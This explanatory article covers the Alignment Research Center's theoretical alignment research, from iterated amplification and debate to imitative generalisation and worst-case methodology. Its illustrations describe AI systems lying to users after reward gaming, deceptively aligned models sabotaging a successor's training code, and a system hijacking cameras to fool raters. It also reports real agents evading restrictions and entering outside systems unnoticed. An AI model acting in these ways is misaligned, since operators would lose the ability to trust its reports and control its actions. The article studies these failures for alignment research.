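# The Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, from iterated amplification to mechanistic explanations of neural networks

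## The Alignment Research Center and the problem it works on

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small American non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. The computer scientist Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 after leading work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Its researchers want methods that would still work on systems far more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of the work is now mathematical, and ARC describes it as a search for formal explanations of why neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, behave as they do.

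Since 2021, language models have grown from unreliable text predictors into agents that write software and operate computers largely on their own. Much of the alignment field responded by experimenting on these models. Even the interpretability team at the AI developer Anthropic, which studies the inner workings of networks, has changed its priorities. It had long aimed to understand networks completely, but now favours research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). ARC instead moved further into theory, just as the systems it worried about became available for study. Why did it do so, and what has come of it?

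Two other organisations are easy to confuse with the Alignment Research Center. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks of machine reasoning, is unrelated, and its "ARC" stands for "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus". ARC Evals, which tested what AI models could do when acting on their own, was part of the Alignment Research Center until 2023 and is now a separate non-profit called METR.

### Intent alignment and the limits of oversight

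ARC set out to work on intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. In *AI alignment*, Christiano writes of machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". Such a machine can still make mistakes. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on the 3rd, and the agent misreads the date and books the 8th. That is a failure of competence, which a better model would probably avoid. Suppose instead that the agent finds the cheapest flight but books a more expensive one because similar choices raised its score in training, then tells the traveller that nothing cheaper was available. That is a failure of intent alignment, and a more capable model may be worse because it will lie more convincingly.

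ARC puts the word "trying" in quotation marks when it writes about machines. The word is shorthand for a pattern in which a model's outputs push towards some result across many circumstances, and it need not imply that the model feels or wishes anything.

The definition also leaves open which wishes a system should serve when people are confused, or when they would later regret what they asked for. ARC has mostly put off this question. In an overview that ARC (2026) published in June, ARC researcher Mike Winer, speaking only for himself, calls it the most neglected part of the group's agenda.

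To find out whether an AI system is trying to do what they want, operators today mostly check its output, or have other people or programs check it, and then train the system towards outputs that were rated highly. This works as long as the ratings reflect quality. An AI system could, for example, write several hundred thousand lines of control software for a regional power grid, and the software could pass every test that engineers run in simulation. It might still contain a routine that hands control of the switches to an outside party under a rare combination of loads. No engineer would have time to understand every line, and some of the design might rest on ideas that none of them could have come up with. They could ask the system whether the software is safe, but if earlier raters had rewarded reassuring answers, they would learn very little from another one.

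People can often check work they could not produce, as when a mathematician verifies a proof she could never have found, but they struggle when faults show up too late or never show up in a form a person would recognise. Raters who cannot tell a sound design from a merely convincing one will give both the same mark, and if convincing designs are easier to produce, training will favour them. Winer treats the gap between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle. On a fundraising page, ARC similarly describes its theory team's aim as training systems to state their beliefs straightforwardly, without working out what a person wants to hear.

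### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The input, whether text or an image, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum (for instance, replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations. Once training has ended, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The largest models have trillions of weights, and no programmer chose any of them by hand.

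Gradient descent sets the weights. The developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this an enormous number of times on different examples.

A toy network can illustrate how this works and where it fails. The network approves or rejects proposed actions. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if the action actually helps the operator and 0 otherwise. Its second input, x₂, is 1 if the action looks good to a rater and 0 otherwise. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. In the training data the two inputs always agree, because every helpful action looks good and every useless one looks bad. The correct output is 1 for helpful actions and 0 for the rest.

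The squared-error loss on a helpful action is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Both weights start at 0, where the loss is 1 and its slope with respect to each weight is −2. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises both weights to 0.2 and reduces the loss to 0.36. After the second step, both weights are 0.32 and the loss is about 0.13. With further steps, each weight approaches 0.5 and the loss approaches zero.

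But any two weights that add up to 1 have zero loss. Had the network started with weights of 1 and 0, or of 0 and 1, gradient descent would have left it exactly where it was. The differences appear only on actions of a type that the training data never contained:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Helpful and looks good (in training) | Looks good, does not help | Helps, looks bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
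| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With weights of 0 and 1, the network has a perfect training record but gives the highest approval score to an action that merely looks good. It differs from the network that tracks the operator's interest in its starting point, and the loss contains no information about that.

Real networks have far more room for this sort of divergence. They still handle new inputs well much of the time, and researchers can only partly explain why. The toy case shows that a low training loss, however low, cannot by itself rule out a model going wrong on new inputs, though it does not show that trained models usually do.

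Winer objects to the obvious remedy, testing on more inputs, because gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to us, "and quite possibly to fool us". Nature has not been optimised in this way, so he is willing to estimate from samples how often people ask for homework help, but not to conclude from a low loss on 100 random inputs that a model's average loss is low. ARC's usual rule is never to assume that a model's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour.

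### Deceptive alignment

This rule matters most for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves another goal, and it may stop behaving well when it judges that training is over.

Suppose a company wants a model to help build its successor. The company gives it thousands of exercises in writing training code, all with known answers. The model does them honestly, because if it failed, it would be retrained and lose the chance to pursue its real goal. The company then gives it the actual job, a run too large for anyone to read every line. The model can tell this from the size of the files, so it plants a flaw that gives the successor the same goal. Winer names this kind of sabotage among the catastrophes that ARC would like to be able to estimate, since the successor might then stage a coup.

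None of the exercises could have exposed this model, because its output on every one matched an honest model's. Adding more exercises helps only if the model mistakes one for a real situation. Penalising the model whenever that happens might make it honest, or might make it better at recognising exercises, and the developer would see the same improvement in the scores either way.

ARC expects that modern methods would lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough, though it allows that practitioners may adapt before the failures become catastrophic. Christiano (2026) expresses more urgency in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He writes that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that it had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thinks recent incidents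 have made this more than a theoretical concern. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* describes a series of such incidents, in which AI agents got around restrictions and entered outside computer systems without the knowledge of OpenAI's researchers. Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but warns that these figures are his subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

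The incidents are good evidence that agents will break rules and escape notice while doing a task, but weaker evidence for deceptive alignment in the strict sense, which requires a model to hold back a goal throughout training and act on it afterwards. An agent that breaks into a server to score well on its current task need not have such a goal.

If behaviour cannot settle the matter, one might read the weights, since the developer has all of them. But they are an unlabelled mass of numbers, which is why researchers commonly call networks black boxes. Cammarata disputes that description in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He claims, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons (the single units that make up a layer) in models with up to trillions of weights.

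ARC wants an account of a network's whole computation that is good enough to predict what the network will do on inputs it has never been run on. A good account of each neuron would fall short of that. Winer considers inspecting a model one neuron at a time, on the grounds that a single neuron cannot be deceptively aligned, and calls this plan extremely bad. Deception would lie in how the parts of the model interact.

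### The organisation

Christiano earned his doctorate at Berkeley and worked from January 2017 to January 2021 at OpenAI, where he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. He dates his leadership of ARC from March 2021. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced it that April as a non-profit "focused on intent alignment research". When ARC advertised for researchers in early 2022, it had two, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to add one or two more. It was seeking strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked internally.

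Public information about ARC's finances is patchy. Intellispect, which republishes American tax data, lists eight employees in December 2022, with revenue of $4.5 million and expenses of $1.4 million for the year. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy lists two grants for general support, one of $265,000 and one of $1.25 million in November 2022. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much AI safety work, appears to have been the largest early donor. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* summarises a donation tracker that credits him with $2.18 million out of $2.52 million, or about 87%. That total omits the larger Open Philanthropy grant, which would reduce his share to about 58%. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also lists ARC as a recipient.

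Some of ARC's early money went to its evaluations team, ARC Evals, which did separate research from the theorists. METR, as the team is now called, dates the announcement of its split from ARC to 19 September 2023 and its new name to 4 December. Christiano served METR as a technical adviser and board member, but METR's *Paul Christiano* page lists him as no longer affiliated.

The separation also makes ARC's later accounts harder to interpret. Impala's *Alignment Research Center*, a directory entry for fundraisers, classes ARC as a grantmaker because it gave about $4.5 million to a single recipient in 2024. That recipient was METR, so ARC's total spending for the year greatly overstates the cost of its theoretical work. METR itself spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, nearly six times what all of ARC had spent in 2022.

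Christiano left ARC in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, and stayed on when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under the next administration. He describes himself as the former technical lead of both. Jacob Hilton ran ARC in his absence. Hilton had worked at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling laws (how performance changes with the size of a model) and interpretability. He also has a doctorate in set theory, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. ARC had paused hiring, according to a notice it published in January 2024.

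In 2026 Christiano came back as executive director, on the view that ARC's theory is a worthwhile bet in case other methods fail. He still advises CAISI. In September he also joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. The foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. Cadena 3 doubts that this will ease wider concern about the industry's influence on policy.

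On 20 September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Xu was no longer listed. Harshita Khera handles operations. The board members are Christiano, Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research.

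## Iterated amplification, 2015 to 2020

Before founding ARC, Christiano developed iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising work that no single person could check. A person answers questions with help from copies of an AI model, a developer trains a new model to imitate those answers, and the person starts again with copies of the new model. Christiano hoped that models trained this way could become far more capable than the person while still answering as the person would want.

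*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) describes the trade-off between safety and ability behind iterated amplification. A developer can train an assistant to imitate a human expert, which is fairly safe because the assistant stays within the range of known human behaviour, but the assistant will not become much better than the expert. Or the developer can reward the assistant for how satisfied its user is with the eventual results. The assistant may then discover strategies that no expert would think of, possibly including ways to fool the user. Christiano wanted to reach superhuman ability without rewarding results.

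### One question through two rounds

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the scheme with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Suppose one design is a tram line and the other is a network of night buses, and a planner wants to know which would better serve the hospital's night staff.

In the first round, the model is untrained and its answers are noise, so the planner ignores them. She cannot answer the whole question in the few minutes she has, but she can look up small facts in the plans, such as when the first tram leaves the hospital or how often the buses run at 5 a.m. She answers many small questions like these, and the developer trains the model to give the same answers, producing model 1.

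In the second round the planner returns to the question about the night staff, whose shift ends at 5 a.m. She splits it into four smaller questions and gives each to a copy of model 1. The answers are that the first tram leaves at 5.30, the tram ride to the eastern suburbs takes 15 minutes, buses leave every 20 minutes, and the bus ride takes 25 minutes. From these she works out that a nurse gets home 45 minutes after her shift by tram, and 35 minutes after it by bus on average, or 45 at worst. She also decides that waiting at a stop before dawn is worse than sitting on a bus, which counts further against the tram, so she answers that the buses are better. The developer then trains model 2 to give this answer, and her answers to many similar questions, directly.

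By the third round, the question about night staff can be one part of a larger question. The planner can ask copies of model 2 about night staff, schoolchildren, shopkeepers and building costs, and use their answers to compare the two designs as a whole.

The training program never receives a score for the right transport plan. The model learns the planner's view about waiting in the dark only from how she combines the answers. Christiano and his co-authors contrast this with systems such as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which otherwise learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search procedure used the network many times to find better ones, and the network was trained to predict the search's results. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas transport policy has no such rule.

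### What each step has to preserve

In amplification, the person and several copies of the model work together to produce a better answer than one copy could. In distillation, a single, faster model learns to reproduce that answer. The argument for safety works by induction. If the current model is aligned and amplification preserves alignment, then the person and the copies are aligned as a group. If distillation also preserves alignment, the next model is aligned too, and the same reasoning applies to each later round.

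Amplification can fail even when every copy is honest and none means harm, because their answers can be combined badly. Suppose the planner asks how to raise passenger satisfaction. One copy correctly reports that the city surveys only daytime passengers, and another correctly reports that daytime service would improve if the night buses stopped. If the planner combines the two answers without considering whom the survey leaves out, the group recommends a plan that harms the night staff.

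Distillation is harder to check. In the second round, anyone could read the planner's four questions and their answers. Model 2 produces its verdict in one step, and its weights need not contain anything like those questions. Christiano and colleagues expected this and saw it as an advantage, since solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But it also means nobody can tell from model 2's answers alone whether it faithfully imitates the planner or is deceptively aligned.

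Cotra therefore requires training techniques narrow enough to add no new aims and lose none of the person's values, and she says that the scheme relies on capabilities researchers did not yet have. One reader replied that he thought the scheme was safe if the new model was trained to imitate the group's answers, but unsafe if it was trained to maximise rewards from the group. A model that maximises rewards can look for answers that the group will overrate. Christiano and his co-authors used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would use rewards.

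Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long worked on AI alignment theory, made the broader complaint that Christiano's answers to his objections each seemed to make some other difficulty worse. He wrote that he could see no "concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" in which the whole scheme worked. The choice between imitation and reward partly supports this complaint, because imitation limits what a model can do wrong, but reward is the more obvious route to systems that could compete with the best unsafe ones.

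### People consulting people

If distillation were perfect, the models would approach an ideal that Christiano described in 2016 and named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answering a question can consult a machine that answers exactly as she would if she could consult the same machine. In effect, she can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies.

Cutting the recursion off at a fixed depth makes the definition easier to handle. Write H(Q) for the person's answer to question Q without help, and H(Q, M) for her answer when she can put questions to M. Then

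HCH₀(Q) = H(Q)

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

In the example, model 1 imitates HCH₀ and model 2 imitates HCH₁. If each person asks ten questions, HCH₅ is a tree of 111,111 people. If each works for ten minutes, the tree does about nine years of full-time work on one question. After six perfect rounds, a model would give the same answer in a single run.

Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems but was the best precise definition he had of what a person would conclude on full reflection. He did not know whether HCH could match the most capable AI systems. He also saw a tension between safety and ability, since a person who is careful about which questions to ask and which answers to trust is harder to mislead but gets less done.

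Iterated amplification depends on the assumption that people can split hard questions into parts that are each easy to judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, gives an example from network security. A person could divide the defence of a set of servers and routers into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After further splitting, someone would only have to say whether one line in a log file looked suspicious. Cotra's version of the assumption is much stronger. She supposes that a person above some threshold of general ability, with enough assistants, memory and time, could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

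Christiano looked for ways the assumption could fail, which he called obstructions. An obstruction divides all possible ways of answering questions into a lower group and an upper group, such that amplifying a member of the lower group never produces anything as good as a member of the upper group. A person who starts in the lower group therefore stays there, no matter how many rounds of amplification the developer runs.

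Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for optimism. Splitting a task among copies need not be efficient, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, their answer is still worth imitating. The copies can also work one after another. Human organisations outperform individuals even though careers and office politics distract their employees, and the copies have no such distractions. But people in organisations usually know what the project is for. An engineer who hears a colleague propose something she tried last week will speak up, whereas someone who only receives one small question and sends back one small answer will never learn that her knowledge was relevant.

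### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and his co-authors tested the training loop on five problems that computers can solve exactly, so that they could check the answers. They also replaced the person with a short program that split each question by a fixed rule. The first problem gives the model a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 positions to another, and asks where position x ends up after k applications. The program used two identities:

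σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find where x lands after 13 moves, the program queries the model for where x lands after 6, queries it again from that position, and looks up the last move. A model that can handle 6 moves can therefore produce training data for 12 and 13, and training on that data lets it produce data for 24 and beyond. Errors build up, because if the model is right 98% of the time for 6 moves, two calls in a row are both right only about 96% of the time. In the experiments, accuracy did fall slightly with each extra level.

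To save on calls to the splitting program, they trained a second model to imitate it and used that model to generate most of the training data. The number of calls they still needed differed between tasks:

| Task | What the model had to work out | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where a position ends up after up to 63 moves | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through a chain of 64 steps | 6,000 |
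| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 | 24,000 |

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compared amplification with training the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than direct training, and used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training required tens of millions of correct answers.

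The gap between thousands and tens of millions is less impressive than it looks, because a call to the splitting program is not equivalent to a correct answer, and the program also received correct answers to the simplest lookups. Still, the experiment showed that the loop could be stable, which was not obvious beforehand because the model was learning from a process built out of copies of itself. It provided no evidence on whether people can split interesting questions, as the authors acknowledged, or on whether distillation preserves alignment, since computing permutations does not involve human interests that the model could act against.

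### Ought's tests with people

Ought, a non-profit research group, directly studied the assumption about splitting problems, using people instead of models. It used the term "factored cognition" for solving a problem through small pieces of work, each done by someone who sees little or nothing of the rest.

Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. In most sessions, a participant had 90 seconds to answer a small question or split it further. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few of the questions they started. Ought believed the participants could have solved many or all of them with more time.

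In a second test, players took turns working on programming puzzles. Each worked for ten minutes and left notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, for a total of about 47 hours, and solved four. One player later recalled spending his whole turn reading a ten-page document.

These results look bad for factored cognition, but they are hard to interpret. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, and others had to work with strangers' buggy code. Players also spent far less time on most puzzles than a large tree of workers would. Ought called the tests exploratory and judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

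Ought (2020) then tried splitting up the evaluation of an argument instead of the work itself. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations, while a second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. It limits what judges see more strictly than debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who usually sees the whole exchange.

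Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 of the 49 claims, and 10 of the 11 were true, a precision of 91%. It also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. But the researchers had chosen the cut-offs after seeing the data, and with other cut-offs precision fell to 60%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the method brittle and could not tell whether two-level arguments worked better than one-level ones. Iterated amplification relies on extra levels helping.

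One false claim the judges accepted was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Elsewhere the review made clear that the characters were older, and one was a college graduate, but those hints were scattered and no short quotation captured them. Under one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases they had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, which is hard to do when seeing only one step.

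### Summarising whole books

A larger test with language models came in 2021, after Christiano had left OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to summarise novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised batches of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. The researchers trained it on summaries people had written and on people's comparisons of pairs of its attempts. A rater needed to read only the text the model had received for that step. The researchers estimated that collecting the data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

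The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, with two people paid to read each one. On a seven-point scale, these readers gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to more than 15%. On average, the model's summaries still scored well below human-written ones, and many read like lists of events.

Training on the upper levels of the tree brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the opening part of each book, with its 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that joined them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The team's last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors from lower levels accumulated, and that inputs at the top were unlike those the model had trained on. They also never did the final distillation, which would have trained a single model to summarize a book directly.

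Some errors came from the splitting itself. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. More context would fix that mistake. It is less clear how the method could summarise a novel in which resentment builds through dozens of small slights, each too minor to be included in its chapter's summary. The authors worry more about this problem, which would also affect a better summariser using the same method.

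### What remains of the approach

People still need ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Episode 45 of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview with the researcher Samuel Albanie about Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety, lists "No human ceiling" among its topics, alongside measures against misalignment. Some people who are optimistic about present methods use a looser form of the induction behind amplification. They argue that today's models are already well aligned, and that each generation can help people supervise a slightly more capable successor. This version does not require anyone to divide hard questions into easy ones, but it relies heavily on the first model being as trustworthy as it seems.

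## Why Christiano turned to worst-case theory in 2021

Until about mid-2017, Christiano thought that something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018, he believed it was missing something fundamental. He gave this account in the comments on *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), his essay on how he planned to look for a better approach. Between 2018 and 2021, he and his colleagues at OpenAI found kinds of knowledge that neither amplification nor debate could elicit from a model. They also worked on a fix, but he then found a theoretical case in which it would fail.

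### Obfuscated arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two AI systems for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. If an answer rests on a million steps, the judge cannot read them all. But an opponent that knows the answer is wrong has a reason to point out a bad step, and the judge then only has to check that one.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people tried this on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to stop these tricks but found no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument supports a false claim with a great many steps, very few of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones.

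Such arguments are easy to build in formal logic. A debater who has to defend a false claim F picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. Her opponent knows F is false but does not know whether A is true, so he cannot tell which assertion to attack. She then defends each assertion in the same way, with a new statement for each. After 20 rounds, her argument has 1,048,576 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

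The opponent can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge would have no good way to tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from arithmetic. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody had found its factors. A debater who insists that it is prime can claim that it has no factor below some number X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. Anyone who could reliably tell which claim was false could factor the number. They conceded that a judge might learn to distrust this argument, since factoring is obviously harder than the test. They were more worried about physics, where they thought they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every question they had studied. They had not systematically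 tested whether fresh experts could find the flaws.

The result weakened the theoretical case for debate. Irving and colleagues had shown that a judge with limited time could, in principle, use debate to solve any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to include problems that take an exponential number of steps to solve. But their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters as limited as real models, a judge could trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions whose supporting argument a debater can write out in full and a judge can check.

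Amplification has the same weakness. The transport planner in the earlier example could split her question into parts that the model does not know how to answer, and nobody could tell that tree of questions from a sound one without expanding all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how natural ways of dividing a problem between debaters still run into this weakness.

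### Knowledge that people cannot check

Debate and amplification are ways of checking step-by-step reasoning. But models also learn by finding patterns in data, and conclusions drawn from those patterns may have no steps to check. A programmer may be right that some code will be hard to maintain, yet have little support for her hunch except that her hunches are usually right.

In 2020 Christiano used the term "inaccessible information" for things a model knows but cannot be trained to report. He counted information as accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check will also report it correctly. Suppose a company trains a model to predict its bank statements, comparing each prediction with the statement that arrives. To predict well, the model may work out who really controls the account and whether the bank would let the company spend the money.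 But the statements don't show either of these things, so the company has no data for training the model to report them. If it rewards answers that sound plausible and fit together, the model can do just as well by working out what the company would believe.

The company could refuse to rely on anything it cannot check. Christiano compared this to running a business only on easily tested metrics. Such a business would end up with unmaintainable code, use up its customers' goodwill, and get into trouble with regulators while its metrics looked fine. He feared that people who did without a model's hidden knowledge would similarly lose to AI systems that used it.

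People can't always rebuild the missing knowledge by dividing up the work, either. Suppose everyone in an amplification tree reads only English, and they are asked what a letter written in Georgian means. A model trained on enough Georgian text may have learned the language, but each person in the tree will still receive words she has never seen, however finely they divide the letter.

Christiano had hoped that the tree could redo the learning itself. Some people would study half of the training data, others would study the rest, and someone would combine their findings. By 2021 he had given up on this idea. The intermediate findings would be too large for the trained model to memorise, and rebuilding them for each new question would take far too much computation. He admitted that nobody had written a very clean argument for this conclusion.

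### Imitative generalisation

Christiano proposed to fix this by searching for the missing knowledge in a form that people can read. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains the idea with photos of dogs. Every husky in the training photos is standing on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. A network trained in the ordinary way may learn to label a photo as a husky if it has a lot of white at the bottom, since this rule works perfectly on the training photos.

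Imitative generalisation searches for a set of written instructions, Z, that would help a person to label the photos. It looks for the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability she assigns to label y for photo x if she assumes the instructions are true, and the sum runs over all the labelled photos. People make some of these judgements, and models learn to imitate them so that the search can cover many versions of Z. Nobody has to study the whole dataset, because each person judges one photo at a time.

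Suppose there are 100 husky photos, and either rule would lead a person to give the correct label a probability of 90%. Suppose also that she gives the sensible rule a prior probability of one in a hundred and the snow rule one in a million. With these invented numbers, the scores (in natural logarithms, where closer to zero is better) are:

| Instructions Z | Prior | Fit to the photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
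| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| A husky is a photo with white pixels at the bottom | −13.8 | −10.5 | −24.4 |

Both rules fit the photos, but people can use their judgement to choose between them. They then use the chosen instructions to label a sample of the new photos, including the ones with grass, and a model learns to imitate their answers. This way, the model doesn't have to work out by itself how to generalize from photos with snow to photos with grass.

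For the Georgian letter, Z might be a dictionary and a grammar. For a system that receives video from cameras, Z would be a description of the world good enough for people to predict the next frame, and perhaps also to tell whether someone had tampered with the camera.

For a while Christiano could think of no case that would clearly defeat amplification and debate with this addition, although he stressed how much remained to be worked out. Gradient descent does not work directly on long texts, and finding a good Z might be much harder than training an ordinary network. Some knowledge also may not fit into words at any reasonable length. Barnes doubted, for example, that people could follow written instructions for predicting how proteins fold. If Z grew to the size of a library, people would need amplification or debate to use it, and the problem of obfuscated arguments could then return.

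Barnes also considered making Z a neural network with notes on its parts, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. People could then use the network's skill without putting all of it into words. But a false note labeling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photos just as well. Barnes hoped that people would reject the note when they saw that the supposed husky detector did not respond to ears, tails or fur. They would have to understand the network well enough to catch a false explanation of it.

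Even with a perfect Z, the final model would imitate people well only on average. If it gave one catastrophic answer in ten million, the flaw would probably go unnoticed during training. Christiano regarded this as a separate problem that would require other methods.

### The worst-case method

Christiano published *My research methodology* on 22 March 2021, as he was setting up ARC. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what large networks learn and how they behave on new inputs. He wanted a training algorithm that would prevent egregious misalignment however those facts turned out.

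Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and trying to describe a plausible way for it to fail. He rejects the algorithm if he finds even one plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned model or can't compete with less careful ways of building AI. He does so even if networks would probably generalise in the right way, because he wants to avoid relying on that.

In Christiano's story, a system predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, asks people to rate the predicted footage, and carries out the plan with the best rating. The system understands the world better than the raters do. One of its plans is to change some configuration files, opening a security hole that no rater would recognise, and then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The attacker takes over the cameras and shows a scene more pleasing than any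 real outcome, so this plan gets the best rating. Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, but he would have rejected the design even if he had thought the failure unlikely, because nothing he knew about the world ruled the story out.

In his story against imitative generalisation, the best model of the world works atom by atom, and it predicts the video by reading the file off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. Any Z that lets people predict the video must then describe the atoms. Adding an explanation of which atoms make up a human being would not improve the predictions, and it would lower the prior by adding claims that might be false, so the search would leave it out. People could then use Z to predict every frame without learning whether anyone is hurt.

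Christiano then found a flaw in this story, because no computer can simulate, atom by atom, a world that contains the computer itself. But the story still works if the model uses a simpler set of concepts that people do not share, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm. One reader objected that people would notice that they could not answer the questions they cared about, and would make the system search again. That might stop them from being fooled, but they would still have no usable model, which is also a failure under this method.

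If nobody could come up with a story of how a precise algorithm would fail, Christiano would build and test it. He would also count it as a success if the failure stories together explained why alignment might be impossible, since that explanation could reveal what any working method would have to assume.

### The case for working on paper

One reason to start with theory was speed, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use very simple cases, because an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere has to work in those too. On paper, they can study failures that existing models are too weak to produce, such as a model taking over the raters' cameras. An algorithm that works in a wide range of imagined cases also has a good chance of working on future models, whatever they look like, so researchers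 should not have to find a new solution at each scale.

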